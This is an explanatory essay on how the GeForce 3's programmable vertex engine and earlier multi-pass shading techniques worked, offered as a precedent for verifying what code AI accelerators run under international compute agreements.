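# From fixed-function graphics to programmable shaders: the GeForce 3 as a precedent for verifying what code AI accelerators run

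## What is the difference between fixed-function and programmable hardware, and why verify what a chip runs?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that draws images from a description of a three-dimensional scene. Until 2001, the GPUs in ordinary personal computers offered a preset list of drawing operations, which programmers could adjust but not add to. Then Nvidia released the GeForce 3, which let programmers load a short program into one part of the chip. Later GPUs ran longer programs with fewer restrictions, and their descendants now train and run AI models. Researchers have begun to ask how to limit what those chips run, or check afterwards what they ran.

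The GeForce 3's influence on later GPUs is well known. In *Happy birthday, GeForce 3*, marking the chip's twenty-fifth year, the graphics analyst Jon Peddie wrote that every GPU still runs on the foundation it laid. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO celebrates 25 years of GeForce 3* quoted the company's head, Jensen Huang, tracing AI back to GeForce through CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general programs on GPUs. But no published work seems to treat the GeForce 3 as evidence about restricting or verifying what AI chips run. Writers on verification tend to look to nuclear arms control instead. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapted its framework from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. The graphics comparison therefore has no established supporters or critics, and is a hypothesis to test, starting with what a graphics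 chip does.

### One triangle through the pipeline

Most 3D scenes consist of triangles. A GPU processes them in a pipeline, a fixed sequence of stages that all work at once, each taking its input from the stage before, like an assembly line. Nvidia's *The Cg Tutorial*, a textbook for an early GPU programming language, describes the stages.

To draw one triangle of a tent's canvas, an application such as a game sends the chip the triangle's three corner points, called vertices. Each vertex has a position and usually other attributes, such as a colour, coordinates that match it to a spot on a texture (an image that covers the surface), and a normal (an arrow showing which way the surface faces).

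The first stage is vertex transformation. The positions arrive in the coordinates of the scene, and the chip has to convert them into positions on the screen. It writes each position as four numbers and multiplies them by a 4×4 matrix that encodes where the camera stands and where it points. That comes to sixteen multiplications and twelve additions per vertex. The same stage computes the lighting. For a matt surface a common formula is

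brightness = max(0, **N** · **L**)

where **N** is the normal and **L** is the direction towards the lamp, both of length one. Canvas that faces the lamp squarely gets a brightness of 1, and canvas edge-on to it gets 0.

Next the chip joins the three vertices into a triangle, trims whatever falls outside the view, and may discard the triangle if it faces away from the camera. In the next step, rasterization, the chip computes which pixels the triangle covers and produces a fragment for each. A fragment is a candidate for a pixel, with a location, a depth, and values that the chip interpolates from the three corners. In the simplest case its colour is a weighted average of the corners' colours, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃, where the weights add up to 1 and the nearest corner counts most. If the tent fills the screen, three vertices can produce millions of fragments.

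The chip then colours each fragment, usually by looking up the texture and combining the result with the interpolated colour. The last stage, raster operations, compares the fragment's depth with the depth stored for that pixel. If the stored depth is nearer, the chip drops the fragment. If not, it may blend the new colour with the old one (for glass, α × new + (1 − α) × old) and then writes the result to the framebuffer, the memory that holds the finished image.

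The GPU has to do all this fast enough to draw 60 images a second, which Nvidia's textbook treats as real time. The screen has a million or more pixels, and the GPU processes most of them several times per image. It therefore makes hundreds of millions of pixel updates every second and also processes tens of millions of vertices. The work splits up well because the chip can process one vertex or fragment without waiting for the result of another.

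### Choosing a setting and supplying a program

In fixed-function hardware, the designers build the arithmetic of each stage into the circuits. The application can choose settings, such as the lamp's position and colour, whether lighting is on, and which of several blending formulas to use, but it cannot supply its own formulas. Suppose an artist wants the canvas to ripple in the wind, with each vertex rising and falling along a sine wave. If the chip has no setting for ripples, the computer's main processor (the CPU) must calculate the new vertex positions and send them to the chip for every image.

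With programmable hardware, the application instead supplies a list of instructions, for example to add a sine of the position and time to the vertex's height, multiply by the camera matrix, and compute the light. The chip fetches and executes the instructions one at a time, starting again from the first for each new vertex. A small program of this kind is called a shader, and the GeForce 3's shader for vertices is called a vertex program.

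Nvidia's textbook calls the older chips "hard-wired". Applications could configure them in various ways but could not reprogram them for "tasks unanticipated by the designers of the hardware". This matters for control because the designer of a fixed-function chip can, in principle, list everything it will ever do before the first one ships, while the designer of a programmable chip can list its instructions but not what people will use them for.

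Before PCs had GPUs, programmers wrote their own drawing algorithms for the CPU. In a sense everything was programmable, but the CPU was too slow to produce convincing 3D. Hard-wired chips sacrificed that flexibility for speed, and the GeForce 3 restored part of it while keeping the speed.

The terms "fixed-function" and "programmable" describe stages of a pipeline better than whole chips, and only part of the GeForce 3 was programmable. Peddie's anniversary piece calls it the first GPU with programmable shaders, but Nvidia's textbook places it in a transitional generation, with real programs for vertices but only a wider choice of settings for pixels. Nvidia's technical paper on the design, *A User-Programmable Vertex Engine*, likewise describes the new unit as embedded in a broader fixed-function pipeline. Current GPUs still do some graphics steps, including rasterization, in dedicated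 circuits.

### From shaders to AI workloads

Several layers of software sit between a user and the chip. A game calls a standard interface such as OpenGL or Direct3D. The driver, software on the host computer that controls the chip, turns those calls into commands. Firmware is the layer below the driver and runs on the chip's own control processors.

What a chip executes can differ a good deal from what an application requests. As GPUs moved to shaders, driver engineers wrote shader code that reproduced the old fixed-function features. An old game could still choose its settings, but the chip ran a program that the game's developers had never seen. A record of the game's requests would therefore have been a poor guide to the instructions the chip ran.

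The corresponding chip in AI is an accelerator, which is built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The usual example is a data-centre GPU. The program it runs is called a kernel, which is like a shader for general computing, so its output doesn't have to be a picture. A typical kernel multiplies two large matrices, which is the same kind of arithmetic as the tent's camera calculation but on a far larger scale.

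A workload is the whole job, such as training a new model or running an existing one to answer users' queries (inference). One workload runs the same kernels an enormous number of times. The workloads that concern Baker and colleagues occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Training and inference both rely heavily on matrix multiplication, so an observer who saw only one matrix multiplication kernel could not tell which job it belonged to.

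Going back to hard-wired chips would seriously limit AI developers, because a circuit designed for this year's models may work poorly for next year's. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that successful AI accelerators are becoming more programmable, as GPUs did, because model structures, training recipes and patterns of memory use keep changing.

### Can, may and did

The phrase "what hardware is allowed to execute" conflates three questions: what a chip can execute, what it is permitted to execute, and what it did execute.

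What a chip *can* execute depends on its design. A hard-wired vertex stage could not produce the tent's ripple, even with permission. Some AI proposals would also limit what chips can do through their design. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found hardware controls that would cap the rate of operations, the numerical precision, or the speed at which chips exchange data.

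A chip may need permission to run code that its hardware is capable of executing. Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware and other system software signed by an approved party, usually the chip's vendor. A chip with signed firmware can still run any kernel a user sends, unless the firmware imposes a limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter control called offline licensing, under which a chip would perform operations only while it held a valid licence.

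Inspectors need evidence to establish what a chip has executed. They might monitor the chip, rerun a sample of the work its operator declared, or rely on attestation, a statement signed by the device about its identity and the software it has loaded.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The GPU in a gaming PC can run almost any program without a licence, and an outsider has no good way to establish what it ran on a given day. But an inspector with good enough evidence could establish exactly what an unrestricted chip had run.

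The GeForce 3 is an imperfect precedent for verification because it changed what a graphics chip can execute, while verification concerns what an accelerator has executed. Still, the range of operations a chip can perform affects how hard it is to verify. If that range is small, an inspector has fewer possibilities to tell apart, but must still find out which settings the user chose and what data the chip processed. Programmable chips are harder to verify because users can write their own programs, so the possibilities are no longer limited to a short list.

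*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) separates monitoring (seeing what computing power is being used for) from verification (proving that a claim of compliance is true) and from enforcement. A power meter at a data centre is a monitoring device, but by itself it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Baker and colleagues also separate verification from enforcement, but they point out that one mechanism can do both. If tamper-proof hardware blocks every prohibited use, it also proves compliance.

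### Why anyone would want to check

The main argument for verification comes from arms control. A state that fears the risks of advanced AI may still refuse to restrain its own developers if it cannot tell whether its rivals are restraining theirs, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. Baker and colleagues therefore treat verification as something states may need before they will sign an agreement, as well as afterwards. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group from China, the United States and elsewhere, similarly argues that verification lets countries pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that the others are keeping them.

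A regulator that could see how exported chips were being used might also have less need to ban their sale to whole countries. Chipmakers have an interest in verification too, because it could help them enforce their terms of service. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who breached Nvidia's terms by buying large numbers of its gaming GPUs and wiring them together for AI training.

All of these parties look to the chips because anyone can copy the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, and send them around the world. Accelerators are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, and high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

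*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the paper's estimate.

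An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If it sustains 40% of that, 10²⁴ operations take 2.5 billion chip-seconds, which is 29 days on a thousand chips or about five years on sixteen. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

So an inspector who finds a thousand busy H100s has reason to look closer, but has not yet found a violation. The same chips could spend the same 29 days answering queries with an existing model, performing just as many operations without breaking any rule. The inspector needs to know something about the workload as well as the number of chips or operations. This is why Scher and colleagues start their monitoring of chip use by distinguishing training from inference.

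Experts disagree about how close anyone is to knowing that reliably. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power, and its division between training and inference, among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that a determined state could get around technical checks, whether built into chips or attached from outside, until research makes substantial progress. The two assessments may differ because they assume different parties are being checked. A cooperative company is far easier to check than a government that intends to cheat.

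Verification also has drawbacks. Inspectors who can see a workload may be able to leak a company's secrets, and a system that shows governments what every large cluster is doing could concentrate power in their hands. A verified count of operations also doesn't prove that a model is safe. Baker and colleagues say that even robust proof that a developer stayed under a limit on operations leaves open whether the limit addresses the danger.

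The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers supply this count themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical way to check it in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

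## What could the GeForce 3 execute that earlier cards could not?

The GeForce 3 could run a user-written program of up to 128 instructions on every vertex in a scene. *NVIDIA GeForce3 Investigation* (Chian, 2001) gives the example of keyframe interpolation, in which an artist models a character in a few poses and the computer blends from one pose to the next. The GeForce 3 could do this blending itself, while a PC with an older card had to do it on the CPU.

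For vertices, the GeForce 3's gain was mostly speed, because an older PC could run the same vertex programs more slowly on its CPU. Pixels were harder to handle on a CPU because a scene has so many of them. Nvidia warned in a white paper on the chip's pixel stage that performance would fall by a factor of 100 on a PC whose graphics hardware did not support the new pixel operations.

### Why Nvidia opened the vertex stage

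OpenGL prescribed a set of calculations for each vertex. Hardware makers offered more by publishing extensions, each with its own settings. Nvidia's *NV_vertex_program* (2004), the specification that brought vertex programs to OpenGL, lists several of these additions, including new ways to generate texture coordinates, new lighting modes and different measures of distance for fog. Engineers also had to make the settings work together, and ten independent on/off settings give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

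Erik Lindholm, Mark Kilgard and Henry Moreton described the design in *A User-Programmable Vertex Engine* (2001). They gave two reasons for letting users write programs. One was this growth in combinations, and the other was that they considered programmability a goal in itself.

The GeForce 3 changed the hardware less than it seemed from outside, because part of what changed in 2001 was who could write the instructions. According to Nvidia's specification, hardware makers had traditionally run OpenGL's vertex calculations on programmable engines of some kind, but had given application writers no access to them. The GeForce 3's vertex engine evolved from a fixed-function pipeline that, in the designers' words, required "considerable knowledge to program". Users of a fixed-function card could choose only from a closed list of operations, though the vendor's own engineers were not necessarily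 limited to that list.

### Inside the vertex engine

The engine worked on registers, small storage slots inside the processor. Nearly all of them held four 32-bit floating-point numbers, which suits graphics because a position has four coordinates (x, y, z and w) and a colour has four components (red, green, blue and opacity).

| Registers | Number | What a vertex program could do | Typical contents |
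|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 16 | Read | Position, normal, colours, texture coordinates |
| Constant | 96 | Read | Camera matrices, lamp positions and colours |
| Temporary | 12 | Read and write | Intermediate results |
| Address | 1 | Write, then use as an index | The number of the constant to read |
| Output | 15 | Write | Transformed position, colours, texture coordinates |

The instruction set had 17 operations. Four did basic arithmetic: copy, add, multiply, and multiply-and-add. Two computed dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers pairwise and add up the results. Another four compared numbers or picked the larger or smaller. Four more computed the reciprocal, reciprocal square root, exponential and logarithm. Two helped with lighting, and one loaded the address register.

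Most of these were SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) operations, so one multiply instruction multiplied four pairs of numbers. An instruction could also reorder, duplicate or negate the components it read. The camera calculation from the tent example, a 4×4 matrix times a position, took four dot-product instructions, one for each row.

The designers chose the GeForce 3's vertex instructions by analysing the code behind fixed-function vertex processing, according to *Case Study* (2010), a Louisiana State University lecture on the chip. The four basic arithmetic operations made up about half of the operations used in that code, and dot products about 40%. The designers left out a divide instruction because taking a reciprocal and then multiplying was faster.

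An instruction took several clock cycles to read its registers, compute and write the result. If the next instruction needed that result, a simple processor would have had to wait. The GeForce 3 worked on other vertices in the meantime. It started an instruction for one vertex, then for a second and a third, and by the time it returned to the first vertex, the result was ready. Every instruction had the same latency (the time from start to finish), so the chip could rotate through the vertices in a simple order and still start one instruction every clock cycle. The programmer could write as if each instruction finished before the next began.

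This scheme works only if the vertices do not depend on each other, which is why Nvidia did not let a vertex program write to the constants. If the program for one vertex could change a constant that the next vertex reads, the chip would have to finish the first vertex before starting the second. Nvidia did provide a separate kind of program, the vertex state program, that could update constants, but an application had to run it explicitly, between batches of vertices.

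### A few lines of a morphing program

Lindholm, Kilgard and Moreton illustrated their paper with a program of 21 instructions that morphs one shape into another and lights the result. Each vertex arrives with two positions, two normals and a weight α between 0 and 1. The blended position is

p = αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂ = α(p₁ − p₂) + p₂

The second form is cheaper, since it needs only a subtraction and a multiply-and-add. With p₁ in input register v[0], p₂ in v[2] and α in the first component of v[15], the program computes it in three lines:

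```
MOV R5, v[2]
ADD R6, v[0], -R5
MAD R6, v[15].x, R6, R5
```

The first line copies p₂ into temporary register R5. The second subtracts it from p₁ and puts the difference in R6. The third multiplies that difference by α and adds p₂. If the x-coordinates of p₁ and p₂ are 10 and 2 and α is 0.25, the difference is 8 and the result is 0.25 × 8 + 2 = 4, a quarter of the way from the second shape to the first. Each instruction handles x, y and z at the same time.

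The first line copies one of the two positions to a temporary register because the hardware did not allow one instruction to read two different input registers.

Another three lines blend the normals in the same way. Three dot products then rotate the blended normal to match the camera's orientation, and four more convert the position. The average of two normals of length one is usually shorter than one, so three instructions restore its length to one by computing the squared length, taking the reciprocal square root and multiplying. The last five instructions compute the lighting and write the colour.

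### Choosing without a branch

Unlike programs in most languages, the GeForce 3's vertex programs could not branch (skip some instructions depending on a condition) or loop (repeat some instructions). The card ran every instruction once, in order, for each vertex.

A program could still make choices, by computing both alternatives and multiplying the unwanted one by zero. Suppose that vertices at or above a snowline should be white and the rest green. The "set on greater or equal" instruction (SGE) compares the vertex's height with the snowline and produces s = 1 if the vertex is high enough and s = 0 if not. Its counterpart, "set on less than" (SLT), produces the opposite value, t. Then

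colour = s × white + t × green

For a vertex above the snowline, this is 1 × white + 0 × green, which is white. Choosing the color takes one instruction for each comparison, plus one multiplication and one multiply-and-add.

The trick can fail under the normal standard for floating-point numbers. Suppose the unwanted alternative divides by the distance to a lamp, and for some vertex that distance is zero. The result is infinity. Under the standard, zero times infinity is "not a number", and adding that to the correct alternative would ruin it. The GeForce 3 therefore departed from the standard. According to the LSU lecture, it treated zero times anything as zero, even if the other factor was infinite or not a number.

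The drawback was that the program always computed both alternatives. Choosing between two calculations of 30 instructions each used about half the limit of 128, whichever one the vertex needed. Repetition also used up instructions, because each pass had to be written out. A programmer could light a scene with four lamps by writing the lamp calculation four times, but could not write a loop that repeated until the answer was accurate enough.

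### What was certain before a program ran

These restrictions made a vertex program unusually easy to analyse. Nvidia defined it as "a finite fixed sequence of instructions with no branching or looping", so every vertex program ends. Programs in general may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program and input, whether the program will stop.

Its cost was just as predictable. The engine ran at 200 MHz, or 200 million clock cycles a second, and started one instruction per cycle, so a program of n instructions could process at most 200 million ÷ n vertices a second. For the morphing program this gives

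200,000,000 ÷ 21 ≈ 9.5 million vertices a second

and Lindholm, Kilgard and Moreton reported about 8 million. A program of the maximum length could process at most about 1.6 million. At 60 images a second, that is about 26,000 vertices per image, against 159,000 for the morphing program. A developer could work out these ceilings just by counting lines.

A reader could also tell from the program text what data the program could access. It could use only the registers in the table above, not the computer's memory. If it used the address register to read a constant outside the range 0 to 95, the result was zeros. Arithmetic errors such as division by zero did not interrupt it. Its output depended only on the vertex's own inputs and the constants, so anyone with those values and the program could work out the correct output, to within the small rounding differences that the specification allowed.

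On any one system, Nvidia went further and required some results to repeat exactly. Some visual effects need several rendering passes (trips of the data through the pipeline, each with its own settings), and the same triangle has to land in exactly the same place each time. Two vertex programs that computed a position with the same instructions and inputs therefore had to produce identical positions. Nvidia did not promise that a vertex program's positions would match those from the fixed-function calculation, because OpenGL does not specify exactly how that calculation works. In that respect, the programmable mode was easier to check than the fixed-function mode, since the user at least knew the sequence of operations.

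But these guarantees applied to one run of the program on one vertex. The application decided how many vertices to send and how many passes to make, and it could change the program between batches. A short program with a known cost could therefore be one step in a job of any length. (Programmers had already used repeated passes to get extra calculations out of fixed-function cards.)

The analysis also revealed little about what a program was for. A program could have up to 128 instructions, each using one of 17 operations, which allows 17¹²⁸, or roughly 10¹⁵⁷, sequences of operations, even before choosing registers. Nobody could list them all in advance and mark the acceptable ones, and Nvidia did not want to. Its specification set minimum standards of precision partly to help with "possibly unexpected applications" outside the usual vertex calculations.

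Even the guaranteed ending did not last long, since Nvidia's next version of the specification, *NV vertex program2*, allowed loops.

### The checks at load time

An application handed its vertex program to the driver as text, and the driver checked it before accepting it. Under Nvidia's specification, a program failed to load if it

- broke the grammar of the language, for example by naming a register that did not exist;
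- had more than 128 instructions;
- never wrote a position for the vertex;
- contained an instruction that read more than one constant register, or more than one input register.

When a program was invalid, OpenGL raised an error, and the developer could look up where the first mistake was in the program's text. The driver could detect some faults, such as a failure to output a vertex position, only after reading the whole program, so it reported their location as the end of the text. If the application tried to draw with a missing or invalid program, OpenGL did not begin drawing.

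Microsoft's DirectX 8, the other main interface for the chip, had a similar check. It called vertex programs "vertex shaders" and set the same limit of 128 instructions. According to *D3DHAL_DP2CREATEVERTEXSHADER structure*, a page of Microsoft's documentation for driver writers, Microsoft's software confirmed that a shader was legal for its version of the shader language before passing it to the card maker's driver.

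These rules kept programs reliable and the hardware feasible to build. The 128-instruction limit matched the size of the chip's instruction memory. Programs had to output a position for each vertex because the next stage could not draw a triangle without knowing where its corners were. The limit of one constant and one input register per instruction presumably reduced how many values the chip had to fetch at once.

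The driver accepted any program that had no more than 128 instructions and followed the other rules, and it would reject a harmless program with 129. It did not check who had written the program, what it was for, or whether it was signed. Secure boot, by contrast, checks only the signature.

The checks also applied to the text that the developer submitted, which was not quite what the chip ran. According to an LSU lecture, Nvidia's software translated each program into the chip's actual instructions, which Nvidia did not document. The lecture says the designers' paper suggests that the submitted and actual instructions were close. Still, an outsider who inspected every line of a vertex program had to trust Nvidia about what reached the hardware.

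### What stayed closed

A vertex program entirely replaced the preset transformation and lighting, so a developer who wanted only to add a ripple to a tent's canvas also had to write the camera calculation and the lighting.

After the vertex program ran, fixed hardware still assembled the triangles, clipped them (trimmed them to the view), divided by w to produce perspective, and rasterized them. *High-Tech And Vertex Juggling*, Thomas Pabst's review for Tom's Hardware at the time, explains that one vertex goes in and one comes out. A program could not create vertices or read other ones. It therefore could not have done the clipping, because cutting one corner off a triangle leaves a shape with four corners.

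Lindholm, Kilgard and Moreton had a further reason not to make clipping programmable. Their paper notes that incorrect clipping could freeze the rasterizer. That would stop the chip from drawing at all, whereas a mistake in a vertex program might only put a triangle in the wrong place or give it the wrong colour.

In *GeForce4*, a 2002 presentation on the next chip in the series, Montrym and Moreton listed clipping and rasterization among the jobs that special-purpose circuits do most efficiently. They predicted that more programmability would not change this.

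The pixel stage was somewhere between fixed-function and programmable. Nvidia advertised "programmable pixel shaders", and the stage was much more flexible than in the previous generation. According to *Texture Shaders*, a presentation for developers by Dominé and Spitzer, the GeForce 3 had four texture units, which look up colours in images, and eight combiner stages, which mix those colours. The GeForce 2 had two of each.

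The GeForce 3 also allowed dependent texture reads, in which the result of one lookup determines where the next one takes place. The card could read a surface's bumps from one texture and use them to find the right spot in a second texture that held the reflected surroundings. The GeForce 2 could not use the result of one lookup in another, so Nvidia described true reflective bump mapping as impossible on that card.

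But developers could only choose among preset operations for the texture units and combiners. Each texture unit performed one of 23 operations, which Nvidia called texture shaders. Each combiner stage, or register combiner, took up to four inputs A, B, C and D and computed A × B + C × D, with a few variations such as dot products or a choice between the two products. Montrym and Moreton still called this a "fixed set of operations" on the later GeForce4. The colours that reached the combiners had only 8 bits per component, compared with 32 bits for the numbers in the vertex engine.

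DirectX 8 presented the pixel stage as a small assembly language, a notation for individual processor instructions. Pabst listed eight instructions for blending textures. Microsoft limited the first version of the language to four texture instructions and eight arithmetic ones. These limits match the four texture units and eight combiner stages, which suggests that a pixel "program" was largely a convenient way to write down each unit's settings. Dominé and Spitzer's examples support this reading by showing the same texture operation both as an ordinary OpenGL setting and as a line of program-like text.

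The line between settings and programs is therefore less sharp than the terms imply. Four texture units with 23 operations each have at most 23⁴ = 279,841 combinations, few enough for a computer to list, and the rules about which operation can follow which exclude many of those. The combiners add many more, because each input can come from several places. A large enough set of settings may be as hard to survey as a short program, even though the designers chose every option in it.

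### Earlier programmable graphics hardware

Programmable graphics chips existed at least fifteen years before the GeForce 3, though people sometimes call it the first. In 1984 Adam Levinthal and Thomas Porter described Chap, a programmable SIMD processor for working on images, which became part of Pixar's image computer. Chap processed a pixel's red, green, blue and opacity values together, much as the GeForce 3 later processed the four components of a vertex.

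Texas Instruments put a programmable graphics processor on a single chip soon afterwards. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Famous Graphics Chips*, the first working TMS34010 dates from December 1985, and a development board went to IBM the following month. Electronic Design's *Texas Instruments TMS34010 and VRAM* describes it as a full 32-bit processor with added graphics instructions, able to serve as a computer's CPU and graphics chip at once. In that sense it was more programmable than the GeForce 3, whose vertex programs could not loop.

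PixelFlow, a research machine that Steven Molnar, John Eyles and John Poulton described in 1992, came closer to modern programmable shading. Researchers at the University of North Carolina later used it to run shading programs written in a high-level language, fast enough for interactive 3D.

Lindholm, Kilgard and Moreton cited both Chap and PixelFlow. They made the narrower claim that their design kept the parallelism that earlier approaches to programmability had given up. The design did this by tightly limiting what a program could do.

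The GeForce 3 also brought programmable graphics to consumers. A DirectX 8 white paper distributed by the card maker EVGA called this the start of programmable graphics hardware "at the consumer level", and described past efforts as proprietary and tied to particular hardware. With a published language, a developer could write one vertex program and expect it to run on any card that supported the standard. Anyone with a PC, the card and the documentation could write such a program and run it without approval.

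## Did fixed-function hardware prevent other kinds of computing?

Fixed-function hardware limited what a graphics chip could compute in one rendering pass, but programmers could feed the result of one pass into the next. In 2000, the year before the GeForce 3, Peercy, Olano and two colleagues at Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations, turned this into a general method. *Interactive Multi-Pass Programmable Shading* describes their compiler, which treated OpenGL as a SIMD computer and translated shaders into sequences of ordinary passes.

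Programmers had been combining passes for years to get shadows, mirror reflections and other effects that their hardware did not offer directly. Quake 3, a 1999 game from id Software, had a scripting language for passes, but its scripts controlled too few of OpenGL's settings for general computation. RenderMan, a standard from the late 1980s, has a shading language with loops, conditionals and functions. Film studios used it to write shaders that described surfaces, and ran them in software. The SGI group wanted to run such shaders interactively on hardware that had no programmable stage.

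### A rendering pass as an instruction

A rendering pass resembles a SIMD instruction. The application chooses the settings and draws an object, and the chip applies the same operations to every pixel the object covers. Peercy and colleagues therefore counted one pass as one instruction, and found a counterpart in OpenGL for each other part of a computer. The table combines their account with a comparison from Olano's course slides, *Multi-Pass Shading*.

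| Part of a SIMD computer | Counterpart in OpenGL |
|---|---|
| Instruction | One rendering pass |
| Array of processors | The pixels of the object |
| Accumulator (holds the running result) | Framebuffer |
| Memory | Textures |
| Arithmetic | Blending |
| Mathematical functions | Lookup tables |
| Conditionals | Alpha and stencil tests |
| Control (which instruction comes next) | The application on the host computer |

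Blending, used to draw things like glass, could also add, subtract or multiply the new colour and the one already in the framebuffer. Standard OpenGL had no setting for division, so the compiler multiplied by the reciprocal.

The chip found the reciprocal in a lookup table of precomputed answers. It copied the framebuffer onto itself, replacing each value with the table's entry for it. Sines worked the same way. For a dot product, the chip multiplied two sets of components, then copied the result through the color matrix to add the three products.

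The framebuffer held only the current result. To save it, the application copied the framebuffer into a texture. When it needed the result again, it drew that texture back over the object.

Conditionals took more steps. Suppose a shader should brighten only the dark pixels. The first passes compare each pixel with a threshold and set its alpha component (normally its opacity) to 0 if it is dark and 1 if it is not. The next pass copies the pixels with the alpha test set to let only zeros through, and marks the ones that pass in the stencil buffer, a mask with a few bits per pixel. Later passes can then change only the marked pixels. The passes for an "else" branch use the opposite mask. The chip had to run both branches whenever the condition varied across the object, as the GeForce 3's vertex programs later did.

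The host computer controlled the loops. To repeat a calculation three times, the application issued the same passes three times. Some loops have to continue until a result is good enough, and different pixels may reach that point at different times. For these, Peercy and colleagues used an OpenGL function called minmax, which finds the smallest and largest values in a block of pixels. Each pixel that needed another iteration kept a non-zero alpha value. If minmax found a non-zero alpha value, the application issued the loop's passes again.

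A PC or workstation with a fixed-function chip could run loops that a GeForce 3 vertex program could not, because the decision to continue was made outside the chip. Unlike a vertex program, such a loop was not guaranteed to end.

### Marble in twelve passes

One of the paper's examples draws a marble surface using noise, a texture of random grey blotches. It adds up copies of the texture at four sizes to imitate the broad bands of real marble and the finer detail inside them.

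If n₁ is the noise value at one pixel for the smallest blotches and n₄ is the value for the largest, the shader computes

v = ((n₁ × ½ + n₂) × ½ + n₃) × ½ + n₄ = n₁/8 + n₂/4 + n₃/2 + n₄

so the largest blotches count most. Suppose the four values at some pixel are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The framebuffer then changes as follows:

| Pass | What the application draws | Blending | Value at this pixel |
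|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The object, covered with noise | Overwrite | 0.40 |
| 2 | The object in flat grey, 0.5 | Multiply | 0.20 |
| 3 | The object, with noise twice as large | Add | 0.40 |
| 4 | The object in flat grey, 0.5 | Multiply | 0.20 |
| 5 | The object, with noise four times as large | Add | 0.50 |
| 6 | The object in flat grey, 0.5 | Multiply | 0.25 |
| 7 | The object, with noise eight times as large | Add | 0.35 |

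Passes 2 to 7 are a loop that runs three times. The host works out the new noise size each time, since it is the same for every pixel.

In pass 8, a lookup table turns 0.35 into a marble colour. Pass 9 saves that colour in a texture. Pass 10 draws the object again with ordinary matt lighting, pass 11 multiplies the lighting by the saved colour, and pass 12 adds a reflection of the surroundings. OpenGL had no marble setting, but all twelve passes used operations its designers had listed.

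Twelve passes is the upper limit, because the compiler merged passes where it could. The paper's example is a calculation A, two texture lookups B and C, and another calculation D, which take four passes if done separately. A card that can perform two lookups at once needs three (A, BC, D), and a card that can combine each calculation with the lookup next to it needs two (AB, CD). The same shader could therefore produce different sequences of passes on different cards.

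Doing this by hand was tedious. Olano's slides show a three-statement shader next to the OpenGL code for its three passes, which is well over a hundred lines long.

### A restricted language on existing machines

Peercy and colleagues gave two demonstrations, and only the first ran on existing graphics hardware. It used a small language called ISL (Interactive Shading Language), in which they wrote the marble shader. They limited ISL to what a system with OpenGL 1.2 and the color matrix could do. Conditionals could vary from pixel to pixel, but a loop had to run the same number of times for every pixel. A shader also could not compute, for each pixel, which spot in a texture to read.

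As with the GeForce 3's vertex programs, a reader could estimate in advance the resources an ISL shader would use. The programmer had to name every stored result, so the source code showed the most temporary storage the shader could need. According to Olano's slides, a shader never took more passes than it had statements, counting a repeated statement each time it ran.

The group timed five ISL shaders on an SGI Octane workstation, drawing images of 512 × 512 pixels. The slowest ran at 4.6 images a second and the fastest at 12.5. Olano's slides put interactive rendering at 10, 30 or 60 images a second, and only the fastest shader reached 10.

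Moving data probably took much of the time, since the system had to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. An image of that size has about 262,000 pixels, but the five shaders wrote between 1.2 and 4.3 million pixels per image, or roughly 5 to 16 times as many. These are high estimates, because the group counted every pixel in a rectangle around the object. The system also ran passes on objects that were hidden behind others.

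Olano's slides address the concern about speed by comparing extra passes to drawing a few extra objects. The comparison is fair for a three-pass shader, but less so for the film shaders in the second demonstration.

### The two features that RenderMan needed

The second demonstration ran the whole RenderMan Shading Language, but on a software version of OpenGL to which the group had added two extensions, color range and pixel texture. Peercy and colleagues described these extensions as "necessary and sufficient" to accelerate fully general shading languages.

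Color range concerned the size and precision of numbers. OpenGL was designed for colours, so it forced every fragment colour into the range from 0 to 1. If a shader added 0.7 and 0.6, the framebuffer stored 1 instead of 1.3, and halving the result gave 0.5 instead of 0.65. Even the simplest RenderMan shaders produce intermediate values outside this range and need finer steps than the hardware of the time provided. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007) notes that early GPUs could output only 8 bits per colour component, which allows only 256 values. On a chip that rounds down, halving the value 100 four times gives 50, 25, 12 and 6, and doubling the result four times gives 96 instead of 100.

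With color range, the framebuffer could hold floating-point numbers and convert them to displayable colours only when sending the image to the screen.

RenderMan lets a shader calculate where to read a texture separately for each pixel. Standard OpenGL does not, because its texture coordinates change evenly across each triangle. The pixel texture extension let the chip use framebuffer values as texture coordinates, which amounts to reading memory at a computed address. It also made much larger lookup tables possible, which the group used for functions such as sine and square root. The GeForce 3's dependent texture reads later offered a limited form of the same ability to read from computed addresses.

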